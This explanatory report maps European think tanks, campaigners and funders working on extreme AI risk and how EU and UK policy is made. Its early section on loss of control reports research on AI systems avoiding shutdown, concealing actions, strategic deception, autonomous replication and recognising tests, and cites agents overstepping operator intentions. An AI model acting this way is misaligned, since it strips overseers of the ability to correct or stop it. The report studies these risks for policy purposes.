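# The AGI policy field in Europe: who works on long-term AI risk, and how they influence governments

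## How European AI law is made and where outsiders can influence it

A few dozen organisations in Brussels, London, Geneva, Berlin, Paris and other European cities try to persuade governments to act on extreme risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They include think tanks, campaign groups and university institutes. None of them can pass a law or fine a company, so their success depends on the officials, ministers and elected politicians who can, and on whether those people know enough about the technology to judge the advice they get.

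### AGI, long-term risk and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, such as writing software or running a research project, but definitions vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, defines it more strictly, as AI that performs as well as humans or better on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Someone who uses the looser definition will expect AGI sooner.

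Long-term risk is the risk that a technology causes large-scale catastrophic or irreversible harm, up to human extinction. The name is slightly misleading, since the harm may happen soon. An AI system that helped an amateur make a biological weapon would count, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that kind of help. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, describes AI safety as covering ways to reduce risks from AI generally, so the term includes much more than preventing catastrophe.

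Loss of control, the most contested of these ideas, means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The argument starts with training, in which developers reward good results but the model may learn something other than what they intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This error is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with a wrong goal could pursue it better by gathering resources, avoiding shutdown and concealing its actions, because those steps help with almost any goal. A catastrophe would also require a deployment that gave the system the opportunity to cause one, for instance through access to cloud computing or an energy grid.

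Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates 19 experimental studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. It assesses whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and would hold outside the laboratory. Its overall verdict is "weakly plausible", which grades the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk and would have found a stronger verdict more useful.

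The two reviews disagree about whether models recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly do. Uuk and colleagues rated such situational awareness "weakly implausible", mainly because the study with the soundest method found evidence against it. Two other studies found evidence for it but could not separate a model's knowledge of itself from memorised text.

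Both reviews also lag behind the technology. Uuk and colleagues covered models up to mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but their evidence dated from before December 2025. In September 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that over the summer AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests the most capable models, had all reported such incidents. An agent that oversteps its task is still far from a system nobody can stop, but these incidents make it harder to argue that the warning signs appear only in contrived experiments.

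Governments that regulate AI before the evidence is conclusive may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Those who favour early action point out that loss of control might be irreversible and that laws take years to make. Uuk and colleagues add that good evidence about the most dangerous abilities may never be available, because a fully realistic test would be irresponsible. They recommend investing in better testing, but warn regulators against taking resources from risks with firmer evidence. These seem better arguments for preparing, by hiring experts and building the means to test models, than for any particular restriction.

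### From the Commission's draft to the final text

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Like most EU law, it went through the ordinary legislative procedure, which requires the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, to agree on the same text.

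With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. Parliament, the Council or a citizens' initiative may ask for one, but the Commission decides whether to propose it, according to the Council of the EU's guide *The ordinary legislative procedure*. Political leaders set the priorities, and officials, often a small number, write the draft. An outside expert can answer a public consultation or talk to these officials before they have settled on an approach. Talking to them early is probably worth more, because once a draft contains a definition, anyone who wants a different one has to argue for changing it.

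In Parliament, the proposal goes to a lead committee, which appoints one member as rapporteur to write Parliament's report and guide the proposal through to the end. The European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* explains that each of the other political groups appoints a shadow rapporteur to coordinate its amendments. These members and their assistants are the people to brief. They may be handling several laws at once, so a finished amendment, with replacement wording and a short justification, helps them more than a long paper about AI risk.

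An organisation that has not made its case by the committee vote has usually missed its best chance in Parliament. In principle the full Parliament can overrule a committee's decision to start negotiating. In the 2019–2024 term, members challenged 20 of 187 such decisions and every challenge failed, according to figures in *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service.

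The Council works on the same proposal in parallel. A working party of national experts goes through the technical points, and Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, handles the politically sensitive ones. The experts act for their governments, so outsiders influence them through national ministries. Someone trusted by the responsible officials in Berlin or Paris can affect their government's position without speaking to anyone in Brussels. Influencing the Council as a whole this way takes contacts in many capitals, which small organisations rarely have.

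Parliament, the Council and the Commission then settle the final text in a closed negotiation called the trilogue. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, and the country holding the Council's six-month presidency negotiates for the governments. They work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the emerging compromise. Staff handle much of the detail in technical meetings, and politicians take the remaining disputes. Of the 415 laws the institutions dealt with in the 2019–2024 term, 118 needed no trilogue. The other 297 took 973 trilogue meetings, a little over three each on average.

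Outsiders have no seat in the negotiations, but they can supply arguments or compromise wording to someone who does. To do this they need to know what is being negotiated, and often they do not. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has repeatedly criticised late and limited access to legislative documents, and Del Monte notes that the four-column documents remain hard to trace. Secrecy gives negotiators room to compromise, but it also favours organisations that have a contact among them. The Commission is supposed to mediate impartially, though some researchers find that it defends its original draft. Parliament and the Council must still vote on the final deal, but they rarely amend it because that would reopen the whole negotiation.

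### Guidelines, codes and enforcement

An EU law enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it specifies none, twenty days after publication, but it may not apply until later, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024). The delay is meant to let governments prepare, but it also gives critics time to seek changes before the rules apply.

For general-purpose models, drafting now returns to the Commission, specifically its AI Office. The office writes guidelines on what the AI Act means and draws up codes of practice with developers, scientists and other experts. It can also test models, demand information and impose sanctions, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

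The AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to deal with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to those models. The 2025 code of practice, which sets out how providers can show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of four such risks to assess. Whoever reads a company's assessment then has to judge whether it is any good.

Outsiders have more formal ways to influence policy at this stage than during a trilogue. Independent scientists can join the AI Office's scientific panel. Think tanks and civil-society groups can seek places on its advisory forum, alongside companies and academics. National officials sit on the AI Board, which coordinates enforcement across member states, so advising a ministry is still a way to have influence. Specialists can also apply for jobs in the AI Office, where one of the six units works on AI safety. Fewer politicians and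 journalists follow this work, and being able to tell a sound safety test from a poor one matters more than it did when the argument was about broad principles.

### Britain

In the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, government business takes precedence in the House of Commons on most days, so a bill without ministers' support rarely gets the time to pass. But ministers can do a great deal without a bill. For example, they founded AISI in 2023 as a research organisation inside a government department, without a statute.

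They can rearrange it just as fast. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the science and technology department, which housed AISI, with the business and trade department and gave digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) presents the wider reorganisation as the prime minister's own decision. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, found expert reaction divided. At the end of November, the website hosting de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed the institute in the old department.

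This makes Britain easier for an outside expert to influence, but the results are less secure. Persuading one minister or adviser may be enough to create a new body, whereas the EU would need a Commission proposal and the approval of two legislatures. But the new body has only the powers that ministers can give it. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models among ten gaps in British AI policy. Without such powers, AISI depends on companies agreeing to hand over their models.

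Committees like this one give outsiders a more public way to influence government. In October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the committee about the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and representatives of four AI companies had to respond at the same session, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A committee can embarrass a minister and get a problem on the record, but it cannot make the government legislate.

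### How to tell whether an organisation had influence

Organisations in this field need to show funders that they have influence, and their critics sometimes have reasons to portray them as powerful. Three kinds of evidence are often cited: access (meetings with officials and seats on expert groups), text (a proposal that later appears in a law) and posts (people from the organisation who get government jobs). All three are useful, but none proves that an organisation changed policy.

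In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) takes influence to mean a causal link between what a group wants and what happens. A meeting alone doesn't establish that link, because officials meet many people and a group may lobby partly to please its own members. A lack of recorded meetings doesn't rule out influence either, because a group may have shaped a draft before anyone else was paying attention. Participants' own accounts can also be unreliable. Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, and decision-makers like to say that nobody swayed them. Dür notes that campaign groups complained that business had all the influence on EU trade policy, while business lobbyists complained about the campaign groups.

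Even the text of a law may not show who influenced it, because several people may have wanted the same words. Palaskas, in *General-Purpose AI regulation*, studied how Parliament pressed for stronger duties on general-purpose AI in the AI Act, and found that its members drew on both civil-society input and Parliament's own earlier resolutions. A campaign group could find its demands in those amendments and still not know whether it had caused them. Conversely, a group that gets nothing it asked for may have stopped something it considered much worse.

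It is hard to tell from a government appointment which outside group, if any, has influenced policy. In September 2026 the British government made Jade Leung vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to its AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Leung had earlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began in Oxford, and at OpenAI. Either could claim a connection, but that would not show that it had changed British policy. Ministers may hire a safety specialist because they have already decided to take safety seriously, and an official's job is to serve the government, not a former employer. Appointments are much better evidence of whether an office has people who understand what it regulates.

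None of the three shows what would have happened without the lobbying. Suppose one could score a law's strictness from 0 to 10. A safety organisation wants 10, an industry association wants 4, and the law comes out at 5. Judged by closeness to the result, the association won easily. But the safety organisation moved the law two points if it would otherwise have been a 3, and achieved nothing if it would have been a 5 anyway. Its meetings, amendments and press releases would look the same in both cases.

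Nobody can rerun a negotiation, so in practice the test means looking for rival explanations. Researchers can check who else asked for the measure, who asked first, and whether an official or a member of Parliament changed position after hearing the argument. Dür recommends combining methods, since tracing a decision step by step tends to miss influence and comparing demands with outcomes tends to overstate it. An unusual clause that one organisation drafted, and that no ministry, party or company had previously requested, is about the best evidence of influence available. A general call for safety testing that Parliament, several governments and some developers also supported is almost no evidence of any one supporter's influence.

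## The organisations working on long-term AI risk in Europe and their funding

The organisations trying to influence European governments on extreme AI risk are mostly small, and several are less than five years old. They all worry about the most capable AI systems. Some draft rules for politicians, some advise one national government, some publish research and some organise protests.

### Brussels advocacy groups and think tanks

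EU law covers so many technical subjects that the institutions have partly outsourced the production of ideas and studies, according to the French government's planning commission (HCSP, 2026). The commission places think tanks somewhere between research and political advocacy. Officials who read their work have to judge whether a think tank is presenting evidence, making a request or, as is often the case, doing both.

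The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit founded in 2014, is one of the more advocacy-focused Brussels groups and by far the richest. It lobbies for specific rules, and Germany's official lobby register publishes some of its requests. One entry, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex* (2025), called for the EU code of practice to require assessments by qualified, independent outsiders. In June 2026 FLI also wanted Germany to start negotiations on a treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate outside meaningful human control, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). FLI runs a reference website on the AI Act that is useful even to people who disagree with its politics.

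The Future Society, another American non-profit, writes policy memos for EU officials and holds roundtables and workshops. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) lists seven senior-level meetings with the Commission, based on the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbying organisations. Two entries have the same date, official and subject, and LobbyFacts warns of duplicates, so the true number is probably six. Three took place in October and November 2023, just before negotiators agreed the AI Act.

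Four of The Future Society's six listed meetings were with Werner Stengg, who worked in a commissioner's private office. The list omits meetings with lower-ranking officials, including those who draft legislation, so the organisation may have had many more contacts. Still, a small organisation's access to the top of the Commission can evidently depend on very few people, any of whom may change jobs.

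The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) writes scenarios and policy options for EU institutions and national governments. One project mapped five possible futures, from slower progress to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself, according to Manifund's funding appeal *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*. CFG's *AI preparedness* recommends AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure and a high-security European data centre, among other measures. A government could want these two even if it thought loss of control over AI unlikely, which probably makes it easier to persuade governments to adopt them.

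CFG also works on biotechnology, climate interventions and neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity), but it no longer has a specialist AI team. Its board decided to turn the advanced AI programme into an independent foundation, Arq, under the programme's director, Max Reddel, according to CFG's *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. The old team had eight members, according to CFG's *Advanced AI*. Two of the others, Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos, had become Arq's research director and chief of staff by June 2026, when they and five co-authors published Europe 2031, a fictional scenario about the continent's decline. Arq was still hiring basic support staff at the time, and a job advertisement, *Operations Associate*, described the role as "an early hire in a fast-growing organization".

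When it announced the split, the Centre for Future Generations said that official EU strategies had cited its research and that it regularly briefed senior policymakers in private. This is evidence that it has access to policymakers and that officials find its work useful enough to cite, but not that it has changed policy.

Pour Demain is a Swiss organisation with a growing Brussels branch. It was recruiting someone to run a team expanding past ten people across Switzerland and Brussels, and to help it prepare for the 2027 Swiss AI Summit. It attributed the expansion to the shift from drafting rules to enforcing them. Its policy staff deal directly with EU institutions, while its researchers work on safety standards, methods for testing models and "glass-box" access, which lets evaluators examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers.

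### National centres in Berlin, Paris and the Netherlands

National centres advise the governments that negotiate in the Council and sit on the AI Board. Philip Fox, European policy lead at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, according to Europe 2031's *About* (2026). Stan van Baarsen, an AI fellow at the Delta Institute in the Netherlands, co-wrote the Dutch National AI Plan. Co-writing a plan gives an expert more say over its wording than commenting on a finished draft.

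The two Paris centres do more specialised work. SaferAI works on how companies measure and manage risk, and in October 2024 it published ratings of leading developers' practices. Regulators and the committees that write technical standards can use this kind of work. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) also addresses the public and diplomats. In September 2025 it and The Future Society helped to organise an international call for "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that governments would agree to prohibit.

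Talos Network, which runs a training fellowship, says that its alumni co-founded Arq, KIRA and CeSIA, and that other alumni work at SaferAI. This shared background makes it easier for the centres to coordinate. It may also mean that officials in Brussels, Berlin and Paris hear similar advice from people who learned the subject together, and mistake it for independent opinions.

### British and university research

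The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), now independent of Oxford University, writes research for governments and AI companies. In July 2023 its researchers led a paper proposing safety standards and reporting duties for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI available at a given time. The co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who know things about the companies' models that outsiders don't but also have a stake in the rules. Their involvement made the proposals better informed but less independent.

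The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, still part of the university, studies technical questions that officials will face if they try to enforce an agreement. In a 2025 report, it examined how countries could check whether others were following international rules on AI.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London is more involved in day-to-day government, advising British officials on AI, biological threats and how the state manages extreme risks in general. In June 2024 it urged the government to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, so that ministers would learn of failures before they became disasters. The Institute for Law & AI, an American organisation with staff in Europe, writes for lawyers and legislators. In 2025 its researchers argued that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, not just their users.

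Such research takes longer than a briefing to reach a minister, and its influence is harder to trace because an official who adopts an idea from a paper may never contact the person who wrote it.

### Campaigners, and the Simon Institute in Geneva

ControlAI and PauseAI try to make it politically harder for governments to do nothing about AI risk. ControlAI, in London, briefs members of Parliament individually and asks them to publicly support binding rules. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had done so. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and relies heavily on volunteers. It wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems until someone can show they are safe. In June 2025 its supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

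FLI runs campaigns and also does think-tank work. One reason to keep the two in separate organisations is that campaigns need publicity, and a think tank that embarrasses an official may lose a contact it took years to acquire.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance advises diplomats at the United Nations. In 2024 it advised on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. Such agreements are rarely binding, but a small country's delegation may have no AI specialist, so competent advice could be more useful to it than to the UK government.

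Most of the examples for the British institutes, the campaigners and the Simon Institute are from 2023 to 2025. Organisations this small can shrink, split or change direction within a year, as CFG did, so these examples are weak evidence of how active each one was by the end of 2026.

### Staff and budgets beside those of technology companies

The Future Society told the Transparency Register that four people spent part of their time on EU policy in 2023, the equivalent of two full-time posts. The reported figure for GovAI is about 1.1 full-time posts. FLI had 29 employees in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, but they cover the United States and other countries as well as Europe.

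The technology industry employs the equivalent of 890 full-time EU lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, an account of research by campaign groups including LobbyControl. Meta spends the most, followed by Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. These estimates are cautious because companies report their spending in ranges, and the researchers used the bottom of each range for all but the smallest. Across all industries, 162 companies declared budgets of more than €1 million, according to a Proto Thema report on a related study.

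| Organisation | What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Whole budget, 2023 | €1.99 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Donations received worldwide, 2025 | €38.5 million |
| Meta | EU lobbying in a year | €10 million |
| Microsoft, Apple and Amazon | EU lobbying in a year | €7 million each |
| 162 companies from all industries | EU lobbying, 2024 | At least €343 million |

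Whether the field looks rich or poor beside the big technology companies depends on which organisation's figures one cites. Meta spends about five times as much on EU lobbying as The Future Society spent on all its work, but FLI took in more during 2025 than Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon together spend on lobbying the EU in a year.

Neither comparison is quite fair, because FLI's income pays for grants, research and campaigns around the world, and the companies lobby on many issues besides AI, including competition and data protection. The companies can also send engineers who built the models under discussion, which a think tank with two people on EU policy can't match.

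The registers don't allow a better comparison. According to LobbyFacts, organisations that declare themselves non-commercial have not had to give the Transparency Register a lobbying budget since September 2021. In Germany, FLI named three people who lobby for it directly and described meetings with members of the Bundestag, but reported €0 in spending and 0.00 full-time posts for 2025. Perhaps the meetings were too infrequent to show up after rounding. Totals based on the official figures therefore leave out FLI's lobbying in Germany.

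Campaigners against corporate lobbying want the EU to make its register legally binding and to punish organisations that enter false data, according to *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026). That would help, but even with accurate data, companies and non-profits would be hard to compare as long as only the companies have to declare their lobbying costs.

### Foundations, donors and governments

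Most of the money comes from philanthropy, much of it from people who made fortunes in technology. The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It mainly distributes the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has supported GovAI and many other organisations. Longview Philanthropy, which advises other donors, directed more than $50 million in 2025 to work on catastrophic risks, including AI and nuclear weapons. Neither is specifically European, so groups in Brussels and Berlin compete with groups in Washington for this money.

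FLI depended on a single donor in 2025. The Lightcone Foundation gave at least €38.46 million of the roughly €38.5 million FLI received in donations, or about 99.9%, according to Lobbyregister. FLI could spend the gift as it chose, and it took no public grants above €10,000. In 2021 it received an even larger donation from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which Longterm Wiki values at $665.8 million.

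The Future Society's income is spread more widely, but not by much. Its five main contributors in 2023 gave amounts equal to about 96% of its budget:

- DALHAP Investments Limited gave €750,000.
- The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave €377,000.
- FLI gave €365,000.
- The Laidir Foundation gave €274,000.
- The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave €155,000.

FLI lobbied on the AI Act in its own name while providing nearly a fifth of the budget of another organisation lobbying on the same law. This was not improper, and the register discloses the funding. But an official who heard similar requests from both should have given the second one less weight as independent confirmation.

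The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that advises the EU, has the most varied list of named supporters. Two foundations, Dreamery and Tanka, covered its basic costs for the first five years, according to CFG's *Our funding*. Dreamery is the foundation of Steven Schuurman, a CFG co-founder who has also funded pro-European and pro-climate political parties. Other supporters pay for particular programmes. They include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research.

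### Whether a few donors set the agenda

Many of the field's people and funders come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Arq, for example, advertised its operations job on the movement's website. During 2026, critics with opposite aims attacked effective altruism in the United States.

In *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student-run Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown through a network of philanthropies, research groups and political committees. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration also accused the movement of spreading "doom". Digital Journal's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) described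 accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. By contrast, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

Williams has a point about money. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A donor who holds shares in an AI company could gain or lose from the rules his grantees propose. It is unclear whether such a donor would gain from strict rules, which would cost Anthropic money but might cost less careful competitors more.

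The accusation of a coordinated plot is weaker, because people who believe that AI could kill everyone would naturally fund research and campaigns about it, and would probably know each other. Forlini also reports the reply that attacks on effective altruism distract from the public's own growing concern about AI. A government could have good reasons to act on a risk even if a few rich people had funded most of the papers describing it.

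The more serious worry is that donors can influence which views officials hear without plotting with researchers or even talking to them. A donor who thinks extinction is the most important AI risk will fund people who agree, and those people will have time to answer consultations and brief ministers. An equally capable person who thinks the danger lies in, say, automated welfare decisions has to find another donor. After several years, officials may see a consensus among experts that partly reflects who could afford to stay in the field. An unrestricted grant doesn't remove the problem, because the organisation will need another grant when it runs out.

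European groups that work on AI and human rights also depend on a few donors. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funding landscape review* (2023) found that two-thirds of the organisations the fund supported in 2023 also received money from at least one of the foundations behind it. They relied especially on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate, and some feared that a change of strategy at these foundations would end their work. They also appear to have less money to compete for than groups working on extreme risk, whose donors seem to be richer. The fund's *Over €5 million raised to ensure AI benefits everyone* announced that a later appeal had raised just over half of its €10 million target. FLI received several times what the appeal had raised from one foundation in a year.

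The organisations' main reply is that they have rules about money and publish where it comes from. The Centre for Future Generations refuses primary funding from governments and companies, takes nothing from political parties and says it is trying to diversify its funding. Its rule still allows smaller sums, such as ARIA's. FLI and The Future Society told the registers that they represent only themselves. These are reasonable safeguards against a company buying a think tank's opinion, but they do little to stop a philanthropist from influencing which opinions are represented in Brussels by choosing which organisations to fund.

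Arq reportedly does not name its funders. Europe 2031 says that its authors did most of the work in their free time, that Arq paid for costs such as the website and translation, and that no money came from the AI industry, but it doesn't say who funds Arq. Two authors have industry interests, since one works at Google DeepMind and another is a partner in a venture capital fund. They took part in a personal capacity, and the project names their employers. Readers can therefore take those interests into account, but they can't judge whether Arq's donors have interests of their own.

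Even when a think tank names its funders, the public may not learn who chose to give the money. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which supports both CFG and The Future Society, manages charitable funds for many wealthy people, who can recommend grants anonymously. A think tank could disclose who chose to make each large grant, what it was for, and which other organisations the donor funds that lobby on the same law. Officials could reasonably ask for this information before appointing anyone to an expert group.

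There is some evidence that shared networks have not produced a single policy position. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that Risto Uuk, FLI's head of European policy and research, publicly rejected on safety grounds Europe 2031's call for large American-style data centres, while Arq's Juijn defended it. Both still assumed that advanced AI should be near the top of Europe's agenda, which is the assumption their donors are most likely to have paid for.

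## Before 2021: university institutes and the question of whether Europe mattered

Academics in Oxford and Cambridge were discussing extreme technological risks with British officials more than a decade before the EU proposed a law on AI. They mostly asked for research and better planning rather than rules on AI. Interest in Brussels came later, and some people who worried about AGI doubted that the EU was worth their time.

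### The Oxford and Cambridge institutes

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led until it closed in 2024, studied existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In July 2008 it helped host a workshop where academics and policymakers discussed how governments, particularly Britain's, could prepare for catastrophes, according to the institute's *Record of the workshop on policy foresight and global catastrophic risks* (2008). The institute also reported that Bostrom went to 10 Downing Street in November 2013 to advise on existential risk and more effective institutions.

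The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012. Rees sat in the House of Lords, so the centre had a contact in Parliament from the start.

Both universities contributed to the 2014 annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) cited a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, of whom only 29 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2050, and an 8% chance that the result would be an existential catastrophe. Beckstead and Ord warned against taking these numbers at face value, partly because people who build AI are not experts in forecasting its effects. They also described a 2009 panel of about 20 leading researchers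 who doubted that humans would lose control of AI on a large scale.

On AI, they asked only for further investigation and for government to include long-term AI risk when it scans for future problems. They wanted more on engineered pathogens, including intelligence on misuse, and regulation that could adapt as the science changed. The report carried a notice that its chapters did not represent government policy.

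Later proposals were similar. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a list written for the UK, recommended that official assessments of catastrophic risk look at least 20 years ahead. A minister could agree to this without having an opinion about AGI, so it was easier to accept, but it did little about AI in particular.

In October 2017 two Cambridge students, Natalie Jones and Tildy Stokes, founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, according to Hilton's *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (2021). Such groups bring together interested MPs and peers but have no formal powers. CSER supported the group and, around the same time, gave evidence to Parliament's committee on AI. The group grew from 23 members in March 2019 to 108 by June 2021. Running it for the last 13 months of that period cost £63,500, which came from charitable funds, one of them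 linked to effective altruism.

In *APPG for Future Generations impact report 2020-2021*, Brian and Hilton (2021), who ran the group, credited it with two policy changes in those 13 months. The Scottish National Party promised a law on the long-term effects of public decisions, and the British government agreed to review its national risk assessment. Brian and Hilton put the cost of a "key policy win" at about £35,000. The claim about the Scottish National Party is fairly strong, because the group had helped an MP draft the resolution that the party adopted. The claim about the risk assessment is weaker, since a government in the middle of a pandemic had an obvious reason to review how it assessed risks.

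### The EU's expert group and its guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which ran until 2020. The Commission asked the group's 52 members for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. The guidelines were voluntary, but they were the Commission's main attempt to define good AI before it proposed a law.

The journalists Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry held 26 of the group's 52 seats, with 23 filled by companies and three by trade associations. They counted four ethics experts and ten representatives of consumer and civil-rights organisations. The chairman sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. Tallinn, one of the field's main donors, was also a member, and two CSER researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, advised the group from outside, according to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines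 published*.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, seems to have pushed harder on long-term risk than any other member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. He had already lectured at the European Parliament in October 2017, and he later expanded the lecture into *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in December 2018, had a short section on "potential longer-term concerns". One of these was AGI that improves itself without supervision. Such a system would design a more powerful successor, which would design another, with no guarantee that its makers' values would survive each redesign. The draft also mentioned conscious machines, which might suffer.

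The experts thought these developments were very unlikely on current evidence but could be very harmful, and recommended spending money to reduce the uncertainty. They admitted the section had been "highly controversial" among them and asked the public for comments.

In the final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, the section had shrunk to a footnote. It said that some members saw strong AI and superintelligence as possible long-term risks while "many others consider this unrealistic". Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed Metzinger and other members, reported that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had helped Metzinger with some of the drafting, but he wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that none of their text made it into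 the final version.

Metzinger lost a second argument, over "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe would rule out. He and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had proposed several, including citizen scoring and research on autonomous weapons. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry representatives got the term removed from the whole document. Metzinger called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" in *AI at the service of society* (2019), his slides for the European Parliament.

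That complaint is reasonable about the red lines, but it doesn't explain what happened to long-term risk. Klöver and Fanta name only academics as threatening to leave over it. Companies may well have been pleased with the result, but the field had failed to persuade other scholars of AI ethics, and having Tallinn in the group evidently didn't make up for that.

The seven requirements in the final text still included human oversight and technical robustness, which people worried about losing control of AI would also want. Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, though he was not proud of them.

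In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised binding legislation (Egmont Institute, 2019). The Commission published a White Paper setting out its plans in February 2020. Two months later, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the expert group complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Yet the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a statement of CSER's achievements for a national research assessment, claimed "a significant influence" on the White Paper. The only evidence it listed was a copy of the advice CSER had sent to the Commission.

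### The case for working on the EU

During the dispute over the guidelines, people in the effective altruism movement were asking whether anyone worried about AGI should build a career in Brussels. *How Europe might matter for AI governance* (Torges, 2019) listed ways Europe could affect AI. Torges, who worked at the Effective Altruism Foundation, acknowledged that nobody he had consulted knew a lot about how European governance worked.

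Torges thought the best reason to work in Europe was that some people had better job prospects there. Many American government jobs exclude foreigners, and the AI companies had few policy posts, so a talented German might achieve more in Brussels even if Washington mattered more. This is a good argument for some Europeans, but it gives Americans no reason to move and donors little reason to prefer Europe.

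The size of Europe's market gives the EU influence over companies based elsewhere, because any company that wants European customers has to follow European rules. If running two versions of a product costs more than following the stricter rules everywhere, the company will follow them everywhere, and EU rules will change products in countries where the EU has no authority. This is called the "Brussels effect". The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Some international companies found it easier to adopt one standard for personal data than to treat Europeans separately. Other governments, apparently including those of China and California, also copied from it.

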